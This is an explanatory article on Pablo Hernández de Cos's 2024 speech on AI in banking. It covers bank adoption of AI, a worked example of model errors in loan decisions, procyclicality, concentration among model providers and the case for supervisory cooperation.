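# Pablo Hernández de Cos's 2024 speech "Managing AI in banking: are we ready to cooperate?"

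## The speaker, his audience and what he had said before

Pablo Hernández de Cos gave the keynote speech *Managing AI in banking: are we ready to cooperate?* in Washington DC on 17 April 2024. He was then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international committee that sets minimum standards for banks. He mainly argued that the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in banking "raises important prudential [bank safety] and financial stability challenges". He said that nobody has yet seen how these systems perform through a full cycle of boom and bust, and that they could make future banking crises worse if nobody checks them. He thought the problems could be solved, provided that central banks and supervisors (the authorities that check whether banks operate safely) adapt and work together.

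The speech is on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that is owned by central banks and hosts the Committee. The wording of the opening comes from that site. The wording of later passages comes from two press reports: Jones's *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning* (2024), written for Reuters, and Central Banking's *Banks' AI models are flawed*.

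Hernández de Cos joined the Bank of Spain as a research economist in 1997 and became its governor in June 2018, which also gave him a seat on the European Central Bank's rate-setting council. He became chair of the Basel Committee in March 2019. When he gave the speech in April 2024, he was near the end of both jobs, and he left the Bank of Spain eight weeks later. He has been general manager of the BIS since July 2025. In November 2026 the leaders of the euro countries chose him as the next president of the European Central Bank. Only formal steps remain, according to McHugh and McNeil's *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head as next European Central Bank president* (2026), and Economía Digital's *Pablo Hernández de Cos, nuevo presidente del Banco Central Europeo* (2026) gives 8 February as the handover date.

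### The Committee and its hosts

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its best-known standards deal with capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Committee has no legal power over any bank or country. Its members agree on a standard and promise to adopt it at home, but the standard binds a bank only once the bank's country, or the European Union, has written it into law. Hernández de Cos has called this "soft law" and said that it depends on trust between the members.

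Basel III, the standards the Committee drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–09, is the obvious example. The EU gave it legal effect through a regulation and a directive of 2013, as Hernández de Cos recalled in his foreword to the Banco de España's supervision report for 2023. The Committee finished the last part in December 2017. More than six years later, the day after he spoke about AI in Washington, he was still asking for full adoption "as soon as possible", and Reuters (2024) noted that banks were pushing back, particularly in the United States. Any common standard on AI would have to go through the same process of agreement and adoption.

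A March 2026 speech on the BIS website describes Basel standards as a "common minimum global baseline" that countries can and should exceed where their banks carry extra risks. Countries need to apply the standards only to internationally active banks, so a small domestic lender may not be covered unless its country's authorities decide otherwise.

The Institute of International Finance, which hosted the speech at its Global Outlook Forum, is a trade association of banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. It argues their case to the Committee when new standards are under discussion. So Hernández de Cos was asking authorities to cooperate in front of an audience made up largely of the firms those authorities oversee. He also told banks, in a passage that Jones quotes, to build the risks of AI into their "day-to-day risk management and governance arrangements".

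### Terms the speech relies on

The speech uses "AI/ML" as shorthand for artificial intelligence and machine learning, meaning programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules a person wrote. A bank can train such a program on records of which past loans were repaid, then use it to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fail to repay. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. A bank might use one to draft a reply to a customer's complaint.

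The concerns can also be divided into microprudential and macroprudential ones. Microprudential concerns are about the safety of individual banks. For example, a supervisor might ask whether a bank's loan model is so optimistic that the bank holds too little capital. Macroprudential concerns are about the safety of the financial system as a whole, such as what would happen if dozens of banks rented their computing from one cloud company and that company failed. A choice that is sensible for each bank can still put the system at risk. If each of those banks picked the most reliable provider on the market, together they would create a weak point that a supervisor would not notice by looking at any one bank alone.

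### Earlier statements, 2022 to 2024

Hernández de Cos had talked about AI in public well before the Washington speech. In September 2022, nearly three months before the release of ChatGPT, he gave the speech *Trust, digitalisation and banking* (2022) at a financial forum in Prague run by the think tank Eurofi. He listed five risks that digital technology poses to banks, including losing customers to online lenders and the cost of computer systems. He then told the audience that GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, had written the list from a few simple prompts. The list was plausible, but when somebody asked the same model to describe Eurofi, it wrote a paragraph recommending Eurofi as the "perfect choice" for an affordable car, with 30 years' experience in the motor industry.

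His argument in Prague was mostly about individual banks. Machine-learning models combine many variables in ways that are not simply additive, which makes it harder than with older models to check the reasoning behind a result. They can also pick up biases and errors from their data. Buying a model from an outside firm adds points where an attacker can get in, and the bank remains responsible for whatever the model does. Hernández de Cos also doubted that such models could cope with unprecedented events, and in a footnote he gave an example from outside finance. Facebook's automatic detection missed the live video of the 2019 Christchurch terror attack because the system would have needed large amounts of similar footage to learn from, and such footage is rare. Severe banking crises are rare too, and this remark comes closest to what he would say in Washington about models that have not been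 through a full cycle.

The rest of the Prague speech was about trust. Some promoters of new financial technology wanted to replace trust in institutions with automatic verification by code. Hernández de Cos answered that this would only move people's trust to code and complex models, which can also be wrong. He suggested that few people would board an aeroplane that no qualified inspector had looked at. He concluded that technology would not replace human judgment in banking or supervision, and was no substitute for cooperation among the Committee's members. He mentioned AI's effect on financial stability only briefly, as part of the last of three subjects on which the Committee planned further work.

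Cooperation became Hernández de Cos's main theme in January 2024, when he spoke to the Financial Times (2024) just before the World Economic Forum in Davos. The newspaper reported that he urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a "blueprint" for dealing with AI and climate change. He argued that supervisors had kept working together through a pandemic and two wars, while governments in other fields had not, and that the right answer on AI was less likely to be found without a coordinated global response. He also said that financial stability was just one dimension of the problem and that others might matter more. He warned that AI "could change the course of history not necessarily for the good" if governments handled those other dimensions badly.

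"Blueprint" was the newspaper's word, and Hernández de Cos was more careful. In the passage that Prakash (2024), in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, took from the Committee's website, he said that "perhaps we can to a certain extent leverage from this experience". He also told the Financial Times that geopolitics was making common agreements "more and more difficult" to reach. His more careful wording seems better, given how long Basel III was taking. In the interview, he argues that governments should cooperate on AI in general, but he hardly mentions what banks do with AI or why that should worry a banking supervisor.

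He gave the third speech, *Cyber risk and its implications for financial stability* (2024), in Bilbao as governor of the Bank of Spain on 12 April 2024, five days before the Washington speech. He said Spain's National Cryptology Centre had registered 107,777 cyber incidents in 2023, up from 42,997 in 2019. The average data leak in 2023 cost a firm $4.45 million worldwide, and $5.9 million in the financial sector. He was at least as worried about banks' dependence on one another. Many rely on a small number of technology suppliers, and he described some cloud companies as "single points of failure", where even an accidental fault could spread through the whole sector.

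In Bilbao, Hernández de Cos mentioned AI only near the end, as a tool for both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to impersonate people more convincingly and to write malicious software, while defenders can use it to spot threats early in large volumes of data and to automate part of their response. His remarks about remedies are more useful for the later argument. If criminals encrypt all of a bank's critical systems and demand a ransom, the bank's survival depends on having the technical means to recover, because capital will not bring the data back. Capital still has some use, because authorities can release the extra buffers they require to protect the whole system, which lets banks keep lending during the disruption. But he thought that money spent on "technological capital" would probably do more good. One of his examples was Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme in which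 banks store encrypted copies of their data in shared facilities so that they can restore it after an attack. If he is right, the standard Basel remedy of more capital may not fit every risk that technology brings.

The Washington speech drew on all three and made the banks' own models the main subject. In Prague, Hernández de Cos had treated those models mainly as a problem for the bank that used them, and in Bilbao he had described hackers and shared suppliers as the danger to the whole system. Now he argued that the models could also endanger the system, because they might strengthen the financial cycle, the long swing of credit and asset prices from boom to bust and back. His call for cooperation therefore included a specific harm in banking for authorities to prevent, which it had lacked in January.

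### How the speech opens

He began with Melvin Kranzberg, a historian who in 1986 published six "laws" of technology. The first is that "technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Kranzberg meant that a technology often has effects far beyond its immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings. By this reasoning, banks can't easily treat AI as simply an improvement to adopt as fast as possible, or as one more tool that existing controls already cover. A loan model that works well at one bank in good years may have other effects once most banks use similar models and the economy weakens.

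Hernández de Cos then said that people in the industry praised AI for making operations more efficient and improving risk management, and warned about data privacy, damage to reputations and "model hallucinations", the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce, such as the paragraph about Eurofi's cars. Some were also discussing how banking might be affected by artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work. He called it "yet-to-be-established" and mentioned it in only one sentence of the opening.

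He thought the bigger picture was missing. The usual warnings mostly concern trouble that a bank can bring on itself or its customers. He asked instead whether AI is "a net positive or negative to global financial stability", and perhaps to society more generally, and whether anyone had thought through all the ways a banking system full of AI might develop. He wondered whether, without stepping back to consider this, "we" were at risk of our own "consensual hallucinations". The phrase recalls William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), which uses it for cyberspace. In the speech, it extends the familiar complaint that language models hallucinate to the audience, since bankers and their supervisors can also talk one another into a confident and false belief.

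Hernández de Cos told his audience, "I shall not attempt to provide a definitive answer to these questions today." Instead, he tried to consider the microprudential and macroprudential sides together. His main message was conditional. AI models "could potentially" amplify crises if they go unchecked, and the challenges are "not insurmountable" if authorities cooperate. A listener could accept this without any view on whether AI will do banking more good than harm. He added the usual notice that the views were his own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member institutions, so the speech did not commit the Basel Committee or any national supervisor to a rule on AI.

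## How banks use AI and what can go wrong inside one bank

Hernández de Cos said that talk about generative AI was turning into action, "with banks starting to use and invest in AI/ML". Others praised the gains in efficiency and risk management, which he called "purported".

Jones reported that Hernández de Cos also promised a longer study of digital finance from the Basel Committee, which published it a month later as *Digitalisation of finance* (2024). The uses of AI it lists include lending decisions, trading, pricing, capital and liquidity planning, fraud detection, money-laundering checks, and chatbots. The Committee thought most banks were still cautious, especially about using AI to deal with customers or to earn revenue.

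The word "starting" understated how established some of these uses were. Banks have used machine learning in lending for many years, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute. Chatbots and automated fraud detection weren't new either. Generative AI, which the speech also included under "AI/ML", was new, and banks were mostly trying it out on internal work such as summarising documents.

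The best figures on benefits come from the banks. HSBC estimates that its AI tool for detecting money laundering finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system while raising 60% fewer alerts, so investigators waste less time on innocent customers. JPMorgan Chase expected to process 230,000 files of customer identity checks in 2025, up from 155,000 in 2022, with 20% fewer staff, which would be about 85% more files per employee. Crisanto and colleagues cite both examples, but the banks have an interest in reporting good results. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) have repeatedly found that banks struggle to measure what their digital projects earn, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025).

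Hernández de Cos has since become more positive about AI's effect on efficiency. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026), a speech given in Mumbai that September, he said that generative AI had so far brought its strongest gains in finance, professional services and information services. He cited studies in which it raised productivity on particular tasks by between 10% and 65%. The gains were clearest in coding, consulting and professional writing, so they are better evidence about a bank's office work than about whether it makes better loans.

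### How far adoption has gone

The ECB directly supervises about 110 of Europe's largest banks and asks them every year which new technologies they use. More than 85% of them used AI in some form by February 2026, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers that November, puts the share at more than 90%, with 85% using generative AI. In the UK, 75% of financial firms had adopted some form of AI, according to a 2024 figure from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, cited in Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026).

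These percentages are a poor measure of how much a bank relies on AI, because even a bank with a single use counts. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes meetings of three to four hours that supervisors held with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring (estimating how likely a borrower is to repay), and ten used it for fraud detection. According to the ECB, the ten credit-scoring banks made up about 67% of all the large banks that reported AI credit scoring in regular operation, and the ten fraud-detection banks about 26% of those that reported AI fraud detection. This implies that roughly 15 large banks, or about one in seven, reported using AI for credit scoring, and roughly 38, or about one in three, for fraud detection.

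By 2025, many large banks routinely used AI to detect fraud, but only a minority used it for credit scoring, often alongside an older model. None of the 13 banks used generative AI for either purpose. They said generative AI for credit scoring took too long to develop, cost too much and was not trustworthy enough. The banks supplied this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against applying it to the whole sector.

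Generative AI became routine elsewhere in the bank. In a 2023 survey by the Institute of International Finance, which later hosted the speech, and the accounting firm EY, firms expected to introduce it gradually while the technology matured. At the end of 2024 Crisanto and colleagues still described banks as experimenting. Fourteen months later Machado said that AI was becoming part of banks' daily operations and that they increasingly used generative AI for computer operations, including coding; for legal and document work; and for customer support and other front-line tasks. A speech on the BIS website that draws on the ECB's workshop findings still describes the use of AI in banking as being at "a relatively early stage". That seems fair for lending decisions, but less so for office work.

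### How one loan application can go wrong

Hernández de Cos named three dangers in the speech's opening: privacy, hallucinations and reputation. According to Central Banking, he also said the risk of misspecification, where a model doesn't match the process it is meant to describe, was "incredibly high". Crisanto and colleagues give a fuller list of risks, most of which can arise in a single hypothetical loan application.

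Suppose Marta, a self-employed courier, asks her bank for €10,000 to replace her van. She earns €2,400 a month, but somebody types €24,000. The bank's model associates high incomes with few defaults, so it puts her chance of default at 1% when it should be 6%. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the amount lent times the share it would lose in a default. If the bank would lose half the money, its expected loss is €300, but the model's estimate gives €50. The bank then charges too little interest and may hold too little capital. A loan officer would probably question a courier's income of €288,000 a year, but the model won't flag it unless someone has built in a check.

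One such mistake hardly matters to a bank, but a faulty data transfer that adds a zero to the income of every self-employed customer could matter a great deal. Only a few banks in the ECB workshops reported that they applied their data standards effectively and adapted them to AI models.

Now suppose staff correct Marta's income. The bank has removed ethnic origin from its data but kept postcodes. If a minority lives mainly in a few districts, and the bank used to lend to people there on worse terms, more of those loans may have failed. The model learns that the postcode predicts default and gives Marta a lower score, although she has never missed a payment. This error may never show up in the data, because the bank cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid. Deleting the postcode may not help either, if shopping or phone records contain the same information.

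Crisanto and colleagues warn that such "alternative" data can perpetuate bias, but they also say AI can make lending less subjective and bring in customers whom banks would otherwise exclude. Which effect is larger depends on the data and on whether anyone tests the results for each group. Bias concerns bank supervisors as well as those who enforce equality law. Machado argues that it threatens a bank's safety when it leads the bank to systematically underestimate or misprice risk. A model that overestimates risk in one district may underestimate it in another, and the bank will then build up underpriced loans there.

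Even with accurate and fair data, the model itself may be wrong. It may have learned chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. If its data on couriers came from years when online shopping was booming, it may rate the job as safer than it is. Or a once accurate model may have become less so as the delivery business changed. Hernández de Cos raises this problem for the whole financial cycle when he warns about misspecification.

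Marta asks why the model rejected her loan application. With a traditional scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, an employee can see which factors led to the rejection. The banks in the workshops mainly used methods based on decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A common version combines hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The effect of Marta's postcode then depends on her income, the age of her account and many other inputs, so the employee can't show her a fixed number of points for it. Software can estimate how much each input changed her score, and most of the banks used such tools.

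Of the nine banks that answered the ECB's question about credit scoring, six called their systems fully explainable and three partly so. Some banks could name the factors behind a result but could not trace the decision in detail. The ECB also found no common understanding of what "explainable" means, so the six banks may not all mean the same thing by it.

An explanation can also be false. Crisanto and colleagues set out four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including that users should be able to understand an explanation and that it should accurately reflect how the system reached its result. A letter telling Marta that her income is too low would be understandable but inaccurate if the real reason for the refusal was her postcode. The bank also needs the real reason, because without it staff can't tell a sound refusal from a faulty one. Machado said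 that a bank unable to explain a model in terms that are meaningful for decisions "cannot truly control that model".

Banks in the workshops sometimes automated small retail loans like the one Marta wants, although banks often say that a person stays involved. Of the nine banks that answered on credit scoring, four said that AI supported a human decision, one said that staff manually reviewed the AI's decisions, one had no person in the process, and three described some other arrangement. At some banks, staff only explained the decision to customers who asked, which may help Marta understand a refusal but means that nobody checked it before she received it.

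She then asks the bank's chatbot whether to apply again. It falsely replies that new borrowers can skip their first three payments free of charge. A large language model builds its answer from words that are likely to follow one another, and lenders advertise payment holidays often enough to make the claim sound plausible. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that hallucinations are a predictable by-product of how today's systems work, according to PYMNTS's *Hallucinations news and trends*. Banks can reduce the problem by having the model search their own documents before it answers, but it may still get their contents wrong.

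A chatbot's false promises can cost a company money. Risk.net reported in *The bank quant who wants to stop GenAI hallucinating* that Air Canada had to compensate a customer over something its chatbot had offered. Even a low error rate matters when a chatbot answers many questions. The Brazilian bank Bradesco's chatbot reportedly answers 283,000 questions a month with 95% accuracy, so about 14,000 answers a month may be wrong. At the Singaporean bank DBS, a chatbot can process a loan application and transfer the money at once, so a mistake could affect a customer before any employee saw it.

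The other two dangers in the speech's opening can arise from the same application. If the bank trains a model on Marta's bank statements, an attacker may be able to manipulate the model into revealing them. Damage to the bank's reputation usually follows another failure, such as a leak, a false promise or a newspaper report that the bank refuses people from her district.

### What existing controls cover

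Many banks in the workshops were confident that their existing systems could handle these risks. Machado partly agreed, calling the industry's decades of experience with complex models "a real asset". His colleague Montagner (2026), in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, went further, suggesting that European banks' greatest risk might be the innovations they fail to pursue. Crisanto and colleagues also give the banks some support, since they regard most AI risks as familiar ones that financial rules already address. They think this may be why most financial authorities have not written separate rules for AI.

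The banks have a good case for credit scoring. Before a bank uses a loan model, people who did not build it can examine its logic and test it on past loans that were not used to build it. Later, they can compare its predictions with what happens. If the model predicted that three in a hundred borrowers would default and six do, something is wrong. None of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so the model in use remained the one they had tested.

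These checks should catch many cases of overfitting and outdated models. They are less likely to catch the bias in Marta's case, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The ECB also found gaps in banks' controls. In fraud detection, for example, few banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for when the AI failed.

Generative AI is harder to check in this way. A bank can compare a loan model's estimate with what later happens, but a chatbot produces text, may answer the same question differently the next day, and has no default rate to be judged against. Risk.net reported that Wells Fargo's head of model risk believed he had found a way to validate language models, but the method was new and banks did not have long experience with it.

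Banks also know less about models they did not build. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Stanford University study that scored ten major AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. A bank can inspect every input to its own loan model, but not to a language model it rents from one of a few large providers. Rapid updates to the rented model can also make the bank's controls obsolete.

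Finally, the people using generative AI may have little experience of checking models. Lawyers, programmers and customer service staff now use it too, and its human-sounding answers can lead them to overestimate it. Some firms banned it while they worked out rules, and others set up senior committees to approve each use. Machado still found cases where computer staff, data scientists, business managers and control departments shared responsibility for AI, but it wasn't clear who answered for what. In a bank like that, Marta could complain about the chatbot's promise and find that each department thought another had checked it.

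## Whether AI could make banking crises worse

Hernández de Cos thought the first test of banks' AI over a full financial cycle "could be some time off". This worried him, Central Banking reported, because AI models "rely heavily on historical patterns", fail to capture how people behave under stress, and "can exacerbate the self-reinforcing features of the financial cycle".

Banks tend to lend freely in good times and cut back in bad times, which amplifies booms and busts. Economists call this procyclicality. Banks did this long before they had machine learning, so AI makes crises worse only if it adds to what older models and human loan officers already do.

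### Why calm years can mislead a model

A financial cycle often lasts well over a decade, so a bank could build a loan model, test it and use it for years without seeing a bust. The pandemic caused a deep recession, but many governments subsidised wages and guaranteed business loans, and fewer borrowers defaulted than banks had feared. A model trained on those years might underestimate how many borrowers would default in another recession.

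Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that banking crises are too rare, and too unlike one another, for machine learning to handle well. A country may go decades between crises, whereas a large bank sees attempted fraud every day. Another obstacle they mention is that objectives are unclear and can change. For example, a bank that normally tries to maximise profit may care only about surviving the week once a crisis starts, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do.

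Depositors change their behaviour too. In an ordinary week people take money out to pay rent or go on holiday, and other people's deposits roughly make up for it. In a run, they withdraw because they expect others to. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. A model trained on the bank's ordinary days would have had no similar event to learn from.

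A model that treats withdrawals as separate decisions would be misspecified, because in a bank run they depend on one another. A loan model has the same weakness if it predicts each borrower's default from that person's income and payment record but leaves out what happens when local employers close and every bank stops lending.

Central Banking quotes Hernández de Cos as calling the risk of misspecification "incredibly high", but gives no number or comparison. That description is plausible for a model that a bank expects to work in a crisis, but would be too sweeping for fraud detection. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that supports this distinction by finding AI well suited to risks with large samples, many repeated events and clear objectives. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote the paper for the scientific committee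 of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system.

### What a shared mistake could cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has €50 billion of loans and a model trained on calm years. The model predicts that 1% of the loans will default next year, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan. The bank therefore expects to lose €0.2 billion (€50 billion × 1% × 40%) and charges enough interest to cover that. Then a recession comes, 4% of the loans default, and the bank loses €0.8 billion. The extra €0.6 billion has to come out of its capital, which could lead it to lend less.

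If the rules require capital worth 8% of loans, a bank with €50 billion of loans needs €4 billion of capital. A bank that started with exactly that amount and is now €0.6 billion short has €3.4 billion, enough for €42.5 billion of loans. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to cut its lending by €7.5 billion, or 15%. Ten such banks using the same model could cut €75 billion at once. Some firms that depended on those loans would then fail, causing more defaults.

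The result depends heavily on the assumption that the banks have no spare capital. A bank that started with €4.6 billion, or 9.2% of its loans, could absorb the whole loss and still meet the requirement. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) describes euro-area banks as having "ample liquidity buffers, sizeable capital headroom and robust profitability". They are therefore less likely to be forced to cut lending on this scale, although a nervous bank may still lend less to protect its spare capital.

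Correcting the model can also reduce lending. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, explain that a bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of default affects whether it lends, how much it lends, what it charges and how much it sets aside for losses. If the bank uses its own models to calculate capital requirements, the estimate affects those too. Under the Basel formula for mortgages, raising the estimate from 1% to 4% lifts the capital needed for a €100 loan from about €4.00 to €9.40, if the bank would lose 40% in a default. The bank would need more than twice as much capital just after losses had reduced what it had. Basel rules limit the increase by requiring banks to base the estimate on long-run average default rates, but this helps only if the bank's records include a bust.

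The same mistake could also have enlarged the boom. A bank that expects few defaults lends cheaply, so more people can buy houses and prices rise. Borrowers in trouble can then sell at a profit instead of defaulting, and the new data seem to confirm the model. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which rising prices make borrowers' collateral more valuable and further borrowing easier. They warn that good results in a boom may lead people to trust AI too much and take greater risks. Research they review found that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, so this trust could disappear just as the bust begins.

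The same losses could occur without AI, because a traditional scorecard trained on the same calm years might also predict 1%. In that case, the AI model would have added nothing to the losses. AI makes the crisis worse if its error is larger than the scorecard's, if more banks share the error or if banks act on its predictions with more confidence. If five of the ten banks had used a model that predicted 4%, and had charged enough interest to cover the losses, the total cut would have fallen from €75 billion to €37.5 billion. But buying models from ten different suppliers might not have helped if all the models had been trained on the same calm years.

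### When banks act alike

Banks can also harm one another even when each model gives sensible advice. For example, every bank's model might recommend selling a bond once its price has fallen by 5%. Selling may protect one bank, but if many banks sell together, the price falls further and other models recommend selling too.

This has happened with much simpler programs. Fauvrelle and Rohár, economists at the euro area's rescue fund, gave two examples in Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*. In 1987, programs meant to limit investors' losses sold shares automatically as prices fell, which made that year's stock market crash worse. In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed after its complex models failed, and its losses threatened other firms. These cases are good evidence that widely used trading rules and trusted models can destabilise markets,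 but weaker evidence on whether modern AI is more dangerous than earlier programs and models.

Hernández de Cos's quoted remarks mostly concern the first problem, a weakness the models share. But his phrase "self-reinforcing" fits the second problem too, since a cycle reinforces itself only when many lenders or investors move in the same direction.

Cecchetti and colleagues examined the connection more systematically by listing eleven features of current AI and five established sources of risk to the financial system, then judging which features could worsen which sources. The five sources include common exposures, where many institutions can lose money from the same event, and heavy borrowing, which amplifies booms and busts. They judged that using similar models could worsen four of the five. They wrote that the effects of heavy borrowing grow if banks respond to bad news in the same way.

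They included reliance on past data, the feature that Hernández de Cos stressed, but ranked it ninth in importance. In their account, poor forecasts of rare events encourage banks to take too much risk and to take the same risks as one another. They linked procyclicality to other features, including similar models and speed. This suggests that the speech's argument needs an extra step. A model trained only on data from calm years mainly endangers the bank that uses it, and it threatens the system when many banks use models with the same weakness.

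The exercise relies on expert judgment. Cecchetti and colleagues did not rate how severe any of the links were, and they wrote that it was "too early to tell" what AI might bring. They also acknowledged that similarity among banks is an old problem, because risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks and the four largest suppliers of financial risk software already have more than half the market. AI would increase the danger only if it made banks more alike than they already are.

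Speed could make similar behaviour harder to stop. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), users handed the task over to the AI in 39% of task-oriented conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures cover all kinds of users, but if banks follow the same trend, staff will have less time to question a decision before it takes effect. However, very fast trading programs have so far done limited damage. When they contributed to a sudden fall in American share futures on 6 May 2010, prices soon recovered. Cecchetti and colleagues say such crashes have affected only a few institutions, though AI could spread them beyond high-speed traders.

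The best experimental evidence comes from simulations in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). The simulations tested large language models and Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. The large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable.

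So a warning about "AI models" in general may be too broad, because a model's design affects how it behaves under stress. The experiment also has little relevance to ordinary lending, since the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used decision trees for credit scoring. It is more relevant to a future in which AI programs decide when to move deposits or sell investments.

### Dependence on a few providers

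Banks that use AI for different purposes can still depend on the same outside provider. One bank might use a language model to check suspicious payments and another to write code, but an outage at the provider would disrupt both. Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, studied this risk for the ECB using surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. EconoTimes reports that the study found shared risks even where institutions used AI for different tasks.

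In Bilbao, Hernández de Cos had warned about shared technology suppliers. His closest reported remark from Washington is more general. In Jones's account, digital innovation would strengthen financial links across borders and between parts of the financial sector.

Some figures suggest that the AI market is concentrated. Funcas, comparing how well Spain, the EU and the United States can manage AI risks in banking, puts the share of the top three model providers in the UK at 44%. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of subscriptions to generative AI. Neither figure measures how much harm a failure would do, which depends on how banks use the models. A bank can manage for a week without a model that summarises meetings, but may not manage for a day without one that approves payments. Replacing a provider can also be expensive, and the high cost of building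 large models keeps new competitors out.

A faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike gives some idea of what could happen. It disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and people had to repair each one by hand. An outage like that does not make loans go bad, so by itself it differs greatly from the credit bust that Hernández de Cos described. It would matter more during a crisis, because customers who were already worried about a bank and could not reach their money might assume that the bank had failed and try to withdraw everything as soon as service returned.

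A provider could also spread a mistake to many banks at once. If dozens of banks rented the same model and an update made it underestimate a certain risk, they could all start underestimating that risk on the same day. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that ordinary stress tests, which follow the loans banks make to one another, do not capture this well. Two banks that have never done business together could still suffer losses from the same faulty update.

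### How an AI boom could reach banks

By late 2026 the ECB was also concerned that investors and companies were borrowing to pay for AI. In its November review, it says that AI firms' share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts and that these firms are taking on more debt. It does not expect a fall in AI investments to do banks much direct harm, but banks could still lose money through their close links with investment funds and other non-bank firms.

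This could cause trouble even if no bank used AI, so the Washington speech's argument about models doesn't cover it. It can still show how banks judge a new technology before they have data from a full cycle. Buchetti and colleagues studied the default estimates that banks reported for private firms in four large euro-area economies. After the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered their estimates by about 5% for borrowers in industries highly exposed to AI. The change is relative, so an estimate of 2% would become 1.9%.

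A change that small would not cause a crisis, but it went in the same direction across many lenders. If the optimism proved wrong, they would all have underestimated the risk of lending to the same borrowers. According to EconoTimes, Weistroffer's study also warns that AI could harm financial institutions through its effects on other companies' businesses.

### Whether AI could make the cycle milder

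A better model could reduce the damage in the worked example. If it had predicted 3% defaults, the bank would have expected to lose €0.6 billion and would have charged more for its loans. The shortfall after the recession would have been €0.2 billion, so the bank would have cut lending by €2.5 billion, a third of the original cut. The higher interest rates might also have discouraged some of the riskiest borrowing during the boom.

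The study by Buchetti and colleagues gives some support to the idea that banks can look beyond the past. Within each market, banks became less favourable towards leading firms relative to their competitors, and this change helped predict later loan problems that the average of banks' estimates had missed. Lenders that already knew an AI-exposed industry well also adjusted their assessments of it more, so the banks did not all make the same judgment. However, the study measures banks' assessments regardless of method, and does not test whether AI improved them.

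Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may help banks imagine and estimate rare events, for example by working through many more crisis scenarios than a human team could. Such forecasts would be hard to check because there are few real crises to compare them with. The few investment funds that advertise their use of AI have performed neither better nor worse than similar funds. This is not encouraging, but it is weak evidence about bank lending because these funds mostly invest in shares.

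Better forecasts could also help authorities. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Antonio Coppola says AI models could give regulators "granular signals" of where the financial system is vulnerable. Coppola thinks this would be especially useful for monitoring hedge funds, pension funds and other non-banks, where much of the risk has moved since governments tightened the rules for banks after 2008.

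The same article raises an objection that the economist Robert Lucas made in the 1970s. Patterns in old data partly reflect the policies in force at the time, and people may behave differently once those policies change. If a regulator restricts a type of property loan because its model shows that such loans often come before a crisis, lenders may move to another type that the model has never connected with trouble. The model's forecasts could then become inaccurate, even if they were accurate before the restriction.

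Variety among models could also calm a crisis, because some banks would keep lending or buying while others pulled back. The most direct support for this comes from the simulations by Anand and colleagues, in which the language models varied more and joined runs less often. But the models were also unpredictable, which makes the results less reassuring. A central bank may find it harder to stop a panic if it cannot tell how models will respond to an emergency loan or a public statement.

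There is still no evidence from a real bust for either view. In November 2026, the ECB described euro-area banks' loan quality as sound, so those banks had not yet used their AI models in the conditions that worried Hernández de Cos.

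## The call for cooperation, its reception and what authorities did next

Hernández de Cos wanted banks and authorities to prepare in advance, since there had been no bust to learn from. He told banks to "anticipate and oversee" the risks of AI "both at the micro and the macro level", as Jones reported, and to make this part of their everyday risk management. Central banks and supervisors should "adjust to this new reality and collaborate effectively", according to the speech's opening. In Jones's account, they also needed to work together across borders and the financial sector to reach "an appropriate regulatory baseline" for overseeing AI.

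A bank can't easily meet the macro part of his request alone, because it doesn't know how many competitors rent the same language model. Only an authority that asks all the banks can find out, and if the banks are in several countries, their authorities have to combine the answers.

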